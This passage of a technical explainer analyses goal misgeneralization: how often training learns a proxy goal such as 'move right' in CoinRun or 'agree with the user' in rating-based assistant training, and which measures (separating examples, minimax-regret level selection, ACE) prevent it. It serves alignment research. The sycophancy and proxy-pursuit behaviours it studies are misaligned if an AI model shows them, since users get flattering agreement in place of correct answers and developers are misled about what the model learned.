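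The factor 1 − 2r assumes that a failure counts against the proxy as much as a success counts for it. Early in reinforcement learning, this overstates the intended goal's advantage. Common methods compare each reward with the reward the agent predicted, and an untrained agent predicts almost none, so a missed reward changes its weights very little. If failures had no effect early on, the factor would be 1 − r and the required shares would double, to 23% for equally easy goals. Once the agent succeeds on most levels, it predicts high rewards, so successes change the weights little and failures supply nearly all of the signal.

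### What happens below that share

With too few separating examples the proxy usually wins the race, but a linear network still learns the intended goal afterwards. After the proxy has finished growing, the intended goal's growth rate drops from 1 to

1 − (1 − 2r)² = 4r(1 − r).

At r = 2% this is 0.078, so the intended goal grows about 13 times more slowly than it did at first. This slowdown does not depend on how easy the proxy is, which affects only how far the intended goal had grown when the proxy finished. The next table assumes a proxy twice as easy as the intended goal, equal starting weights of 10⁻⁶ and a learning rate of 0.1. Without the proxy, the intended goal would need about 140 steps.

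| Share of separating examples | Growth rate after the proxy | Steps until the intended goal is learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 230 |
| 2% | 0.078 | 920 |
| 1% | 0.040 | 1,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.0040 | 17,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.00004 | 1.7 million |

Whether a flip lasts therefore depends on how long training runs. In each of these rows, the model fully learns the proxy within the first 90 steps, and a developer who stopped at step 200 would ship a model that had learned the proxy.

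A ReLU network may memorize the separating examples instead of learning the intended goal if those examples repeat often enough. An agent trained on a fixed set of 1,000 levels, of which 20 are separating, could memorize those 20. The linear calculation is probably a better guide for an agent that receives newly generated levels throughout training, because it cannot memorize them in this way.

### CoinRun

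Langosco and colleagues tested separating examples in CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives the only reward (10) and ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "move right" and "get the coin" required the same behaviour. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, then put the coin at a random reachable place. On all ten seeds, the agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

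The variety of platforms and enemies across all those levels didn't help, because the coin's position never varied. The researchers then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in between 0% and 20% of the levels. They tested each agent on levels with randomly placed coins and counted how often it missed the coin and reached the end. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure, and larger shares reduced it further.

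The baseline was how often an agent picks up an invisible coin by accident. Even agents that had never seen a randomly placed coin in training failed somewhat less often than this baseline implies, so the coin influenced them slightly.

By the race formula, far more than 2% of levels would have needed a random coin. If ten seeds all learn the proxy, the intended goal could still win on up to 26% of seeds, and at σ = 10⁻⁶ the proxy needs to be only about 6% easier to produce that rate. Even with so small a lead, a 1% flip rate requires a separating share of 14%. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that in *CoinRun* a policy that only ever moved right, with or without a jump, collected a randomly placed coin in 55.50% of levels. Fewer than half of random placements therefore separate the two goals, so a separating share of 14% requires random coins in about 31% of levels.

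The most likely explanation of the gap is that the network keeps learning the intended goal slowly after the race. With randomly placed coins in 2% of levels, the proxy fails on about 0.9% of levels, and the intended goal would still grow at about 1/28 of its initial speed, which may well be enough over 200 million time steps. The two numbers also measure different things. The CoinRun curve counts failures across levels, and a large reduction in those failures is a weaker result than 99 out of 100 seeds learning to seek the coin.

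Where the examples separate the goals matters as well as how many there are. In a maze game, a mouse found its cheese in the top right corner of every training level and learned to go to the corner. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a square region at that corner, and enlarged the region from 1 to 16 cells on a side. The agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. In a region of 4 × 4 cells, the cheese is away from the corner in up to 94% of the levels, so r looks very large. But a mouse that runs to the corner and then searches nearby loses little, because training discounted future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, and ten wasted steps reduce the reward by about 1%.

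A smaller change to training was enough in CoinRun. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with the training coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. The trained agent found coins anywhere in the level. This may be because an agent that only runs right passes a coin that is slightly out of place, gets stuck against a wall, and receives no reward.

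The experiments also suggest that an agent may not learn a single goal. Each agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward, and the two share most of a network. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. A developer who inspected only the critic would conclude that the agent was heading for the wall, when it had learned to move right.

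### Training on the levels where the agent loses most

A developer with few separating levels can train on them more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a way to do this automatically. It uses *regret*, which is the best possible policy's return (discounted total reward) on a level minus the agent's return. An agent that follows a proxy has no regret on ordinary levels and high regret on separating ones. In minimax training, an adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on them.

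One of the paper's two results on this assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If the share of separating levels is at most ε, training may find a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. Such a policy loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each separating level, so its average loss is no more than that share. When the coin is placed randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels, the policy that always moves right would miss only about 0.9% of the coins, so stopping training within 1% of the best return doesn't rule it out. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, and the race formulas address how probable it is.

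The other result concerns a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy plays every level optimally, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. The agent's regret is then at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels. This guarantee weakens when the agent sees only part of the level, because there may be no single policy that is optimal on two levels that look alike.

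Regret works better here than low reward would as the adversary's criterion for choosing mazes. Some random mazes have no route to the cheese, and an adversary that looked for low reward would keep choosing those, although the agent can learn nothing from them. An adversary that looks for high regret avoids them because their regret is zero.

The experiments used three maze games, with separating levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the underlying mixture. The proxy is the top left corner in *Cheese in the Corner* and a dish that usually lies under the cheese in *Cheese on a Dish*. *Keys and Chests* is the game described above. *Domain randomization*, the standard method, draws new levels from the mixture without selection. *Prioritized level replay* stores levels with high regret and trains on them again. *ACCEL* also makes small random edits to the stored levels. Both regret-based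 methods need an estimate of the best possible return to calculate regret. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has reached on that level, and the exact one comes from solving the level with a graph algorithm.

| Training method | Share of separating levels at which agents pursue the true goal |
|---|---|
| Domain randomization | About 10% in the Corner and Keys games, about 1% in the Dish game |
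| Replay or ACCEL, either estimate | 1% or less in the Corner game |
| ACCEL with exact regret | Every share above zero that was tried, in all three games |
| ACCEL with estimated regret | Worse than domain randomization in the Keys game |

Replay with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret methods overall. ACCEL failed in the Keys game because the highest return so far is a poor guide to what is possible on a separating level. Such a level has ten keys and only three chests, so an agent rarely reaches a high return by luck. The adversary therefore underrates these levels, which are the ones that matter.

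Suppose 1% of the levels in the mixture are separating levels and the intended goal needs a 12% share to win the race. The adversary then has to replay each separating level about 13 times as often as an ordinary one. If the share of separating levels is 0.001%, it has to replay each one about 13,000 times as often, and a method that can only replay levels must first come across one. When the mixture contained no separating levels, replay alone could not increase their share, but ACCEL could still prevent misgeneralization if its edits were able to move the cheese.

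The closeness of the 10% for domain randomization to the calculated 12% for equally easy goals is probably a coincidence. Agents trained without separating levels pursued the proxy, which suggests that it was the easier goal, and overcoming an easier proxy would take a larger share of separating levels. Longer training made domain randomization slightly more robust in the Dish game, which fits the account in which the intended goal catches up late.

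A switch of goal can also be partial. The researchers took one trained policy per setting in the Corner game and tested it on 122 versions of a single maze that differed only in where the cheese lay. Agents trained with more separating levels or a better adversary found the cheese in a larger part of the maze. An agent can evidently learn the intended goal for some positions and the proxy for others, so it may pass a test that puts the cheese in one unusual place but fail when the cheese is elsewhere.

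### Language models

None of the repeated-seed fine-tuning studies described so far measures how large an advantage the intended goal needs. McCoy and colleagues used the same training sentences in all 100 runs, so their results show how often the model relied on a shortcut at a single advantage of unknown size. Finding the threshold would require repeating the experiment while varying the share of training sentences on which the shortcut fails.

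The calculation can still be adapted. Fine-tuning starts from a network that pretraining has shaped, so neither goal starts from a tiny random weight. Suppose pretraining leaves the proxy's path h times as large as the intended goal's, and the proxy starts at size u. The intended goal then wins the race if

δ > ln h / ln(1/u).

With h = 3 and u = 10⁻⁶, an advantage of 0.08 is enough, which requires 4% separating examples if the goals are equally easy. With u = 0.1, the same threefold head start requires an advantage of 0.48, or 16% separating examples, because less growth remains in which the intended goal can overtake the proxy.

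All fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model share its head start, so ten runs with different seeds may all learn the proxy or all learn the intended goal. Their agreement doesn't carry over to another pretrained model, as the strong effect of the pretraining seed in Yang and Park's experiments also suggests.

Suppose an assistant is trained on human ratings, where the intended goal is to answer correctly and the proxy is to agree with the user. The two goals conflict only on prompts where the user is mistaken, so these are the separating examples. If users are right in 95% of prompts, r is 5%, and once the assistant has learned to agree, it learns to answer correctly about five times more slowly than it would have at the start.

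Ratings add a problem that the maze games lack, because raters may reward agreement with their own views even when those views are wrong. Let w be the share of separating examples on which the rater prefers the wrong answer. The intended goal's rate is then 1 − 2rw and the proxy's is 1 − 2r(1 − w). With w = 25%, the separating share needed at σ = 10⁻⁶ rises from 12% to 21%. At w = 50%, separating examples give neither goal an advantage, and above 50% each additional one favours agreement.

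Narrow training data can also fail to separate two goals at all. A model fine-tuned only on legal letters, all of them formal, can learn to be formal in legal letters or to be formal everywhere. Both rules fit every example, so r is zero however many letters the developer collects, and which one the model learns depends on each rule's head start and how easy it is to learn. Including ordinary conversations in the training data would separate the two rules.

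### Ways to widen the margin

The developer can change each quantity in the formula. The common starting point is a proxy 20% easier than the intended goal, 2% separating examples, and one path per goal with σ = 10⁻⁶. In this case the intended goal wins on only 8% of seeds. The table gives the change each measure needs on its own to raise that share to 99%, or the nearest equivalent.

| Measure | Change needed | Weak point |
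|---|---|---|
| More separating examples | From 2% to 18% of the data | Someone has to know the proxy and supply a correct reward |
| Harder proxy | Ease cut from 1.2 to 0.8 | The proxy's cue may be part of the real task |
| Easier intended goal | Growth rate raised by 50% | The cue may be missing after deployment |
| Earlier correction | The 18% has to be in place from the first step | On a typical seed a later start also works, which can mislead |
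| Several seeds | 38 runs for a 95% chance that one succeeds | The next version draws a new seed |

The first three measures combine well because they all act on the product k·(1 − 2r), which has to fall to about 0.77. Raising the separating share to 10% and cutting the proxy's ease to 0.96 is enough, and both changes are modest. In the maze that confused Ramanauskas and Şimşek's predecessors, a thicker line would have stayed visible when the picture was shrunk and made shape an easier goal to learn, with almost no extra effort.

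Timing matters more in the worst case than on average. If both goals start at the same size, raising the separating share to 18% still works after the proxy has completed 70% of its growth. But the 1% standard concerns the seeds on which the intended goal starts far behind, and on those seeds the share must be raised without delay. The experiments on late intervention showed that correction takes longer and may be incomplete once the proxy has settled.

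Training several seeds and choosing among them doesn't change the margin, but it becomes efficient once the odds are reasonable. In the example above, when 10% of examples separate the goals, the network learns the intended goal on 67% of seeds, so three runs give a 97% chance of at least one good model. The developer then needs test examples that separate the goals to identify a good run. If a model is too expensive to train three times, the margin has to come from the data.

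### Proxies that nobody has thought of

All of this assumes that the developer knows the proxy. Someone who never thought of "move right" as a possible goal would have had no reason to move the coin. Langosco and colleagues argue that complex tasks are full of proxies, and the agents that responded to one colour channel of the image show how unexpected a proxy can be.

The more proxies there are, the more likely the intended goal is to lose to at least one. If there are 20 and it loses to each on 1% of seeds, independently, it loses to at least one on 18% of seeds. The share of separating examples doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of proxies, because one example can separate the intended goal from many of them. Levels with a randomly placed coin separate it from "move right", "go to the wall" and "go to the end of the level" all at once. A developer can therefore randomize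 every property that is easy to randomize, in the same 12% of levels, without knowing which one the agent would have used. This protects only against proxies based on those properties. The 100,000 CoinRun levels with a fixed coin varied in other ways, which didn't protect against proxies based on the coin's position.

Regret-based training is more general, since the adversary needs no list of proxies. Any policy that gives up reward on a level produces regret there, whatever goal it pursues. The method must be able to reach the separating levels, through the mixture or through edits, and it needs a correct reward on them; the paper assumes both. It also suggests that more capable systems will make better adversaries, so the protection would grow with the danger. That seems plausible where a program can generate the levels and check the outcome, as in a maze, but much less clear for an assistant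 whose reward comes from human judgement. Raters are most likely to be wrong on unusual cases, and an adversary searching for high regret would select those cases.

Armstrong and colleagues instead let the agent collect unlabelled examples from the new environment and asked a person about them. They trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun levels, then let it explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins and recorded the first 50 time steps of each, without any reward. Their algorithm, ACE, compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two hypotheses, that the reward was for reaching the right end or for getting the coin. A person looked at one typical image for each hypothesis and picked the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps on the chosen hypothesis, still without real reward.

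Tested on 50,000 levels with random coins, the agents collected the coin at these rates:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximizing the average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent's small lead over the policy that always moves right probably comes from dodging monsters and pits. In one level, the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall. The ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The result is hard to check because the algorithm is proprietary, and the paper does not report how much the results varied between seeds.

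With this approach, the developer does not need to know the proxy goal, but does need a sample of the environment where the proxy fails. This helps when the developer can collect that sample before the agent does any harm, and when one of the hypotheses is the intended goal. If every situation the developer can reach before deployment rewards both goals equally, neither regret nor a human choosing between images can distinguish them. The agent would then have to notice that a situation is unfamiliar and ask for help, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* mentions for this case but does not test.
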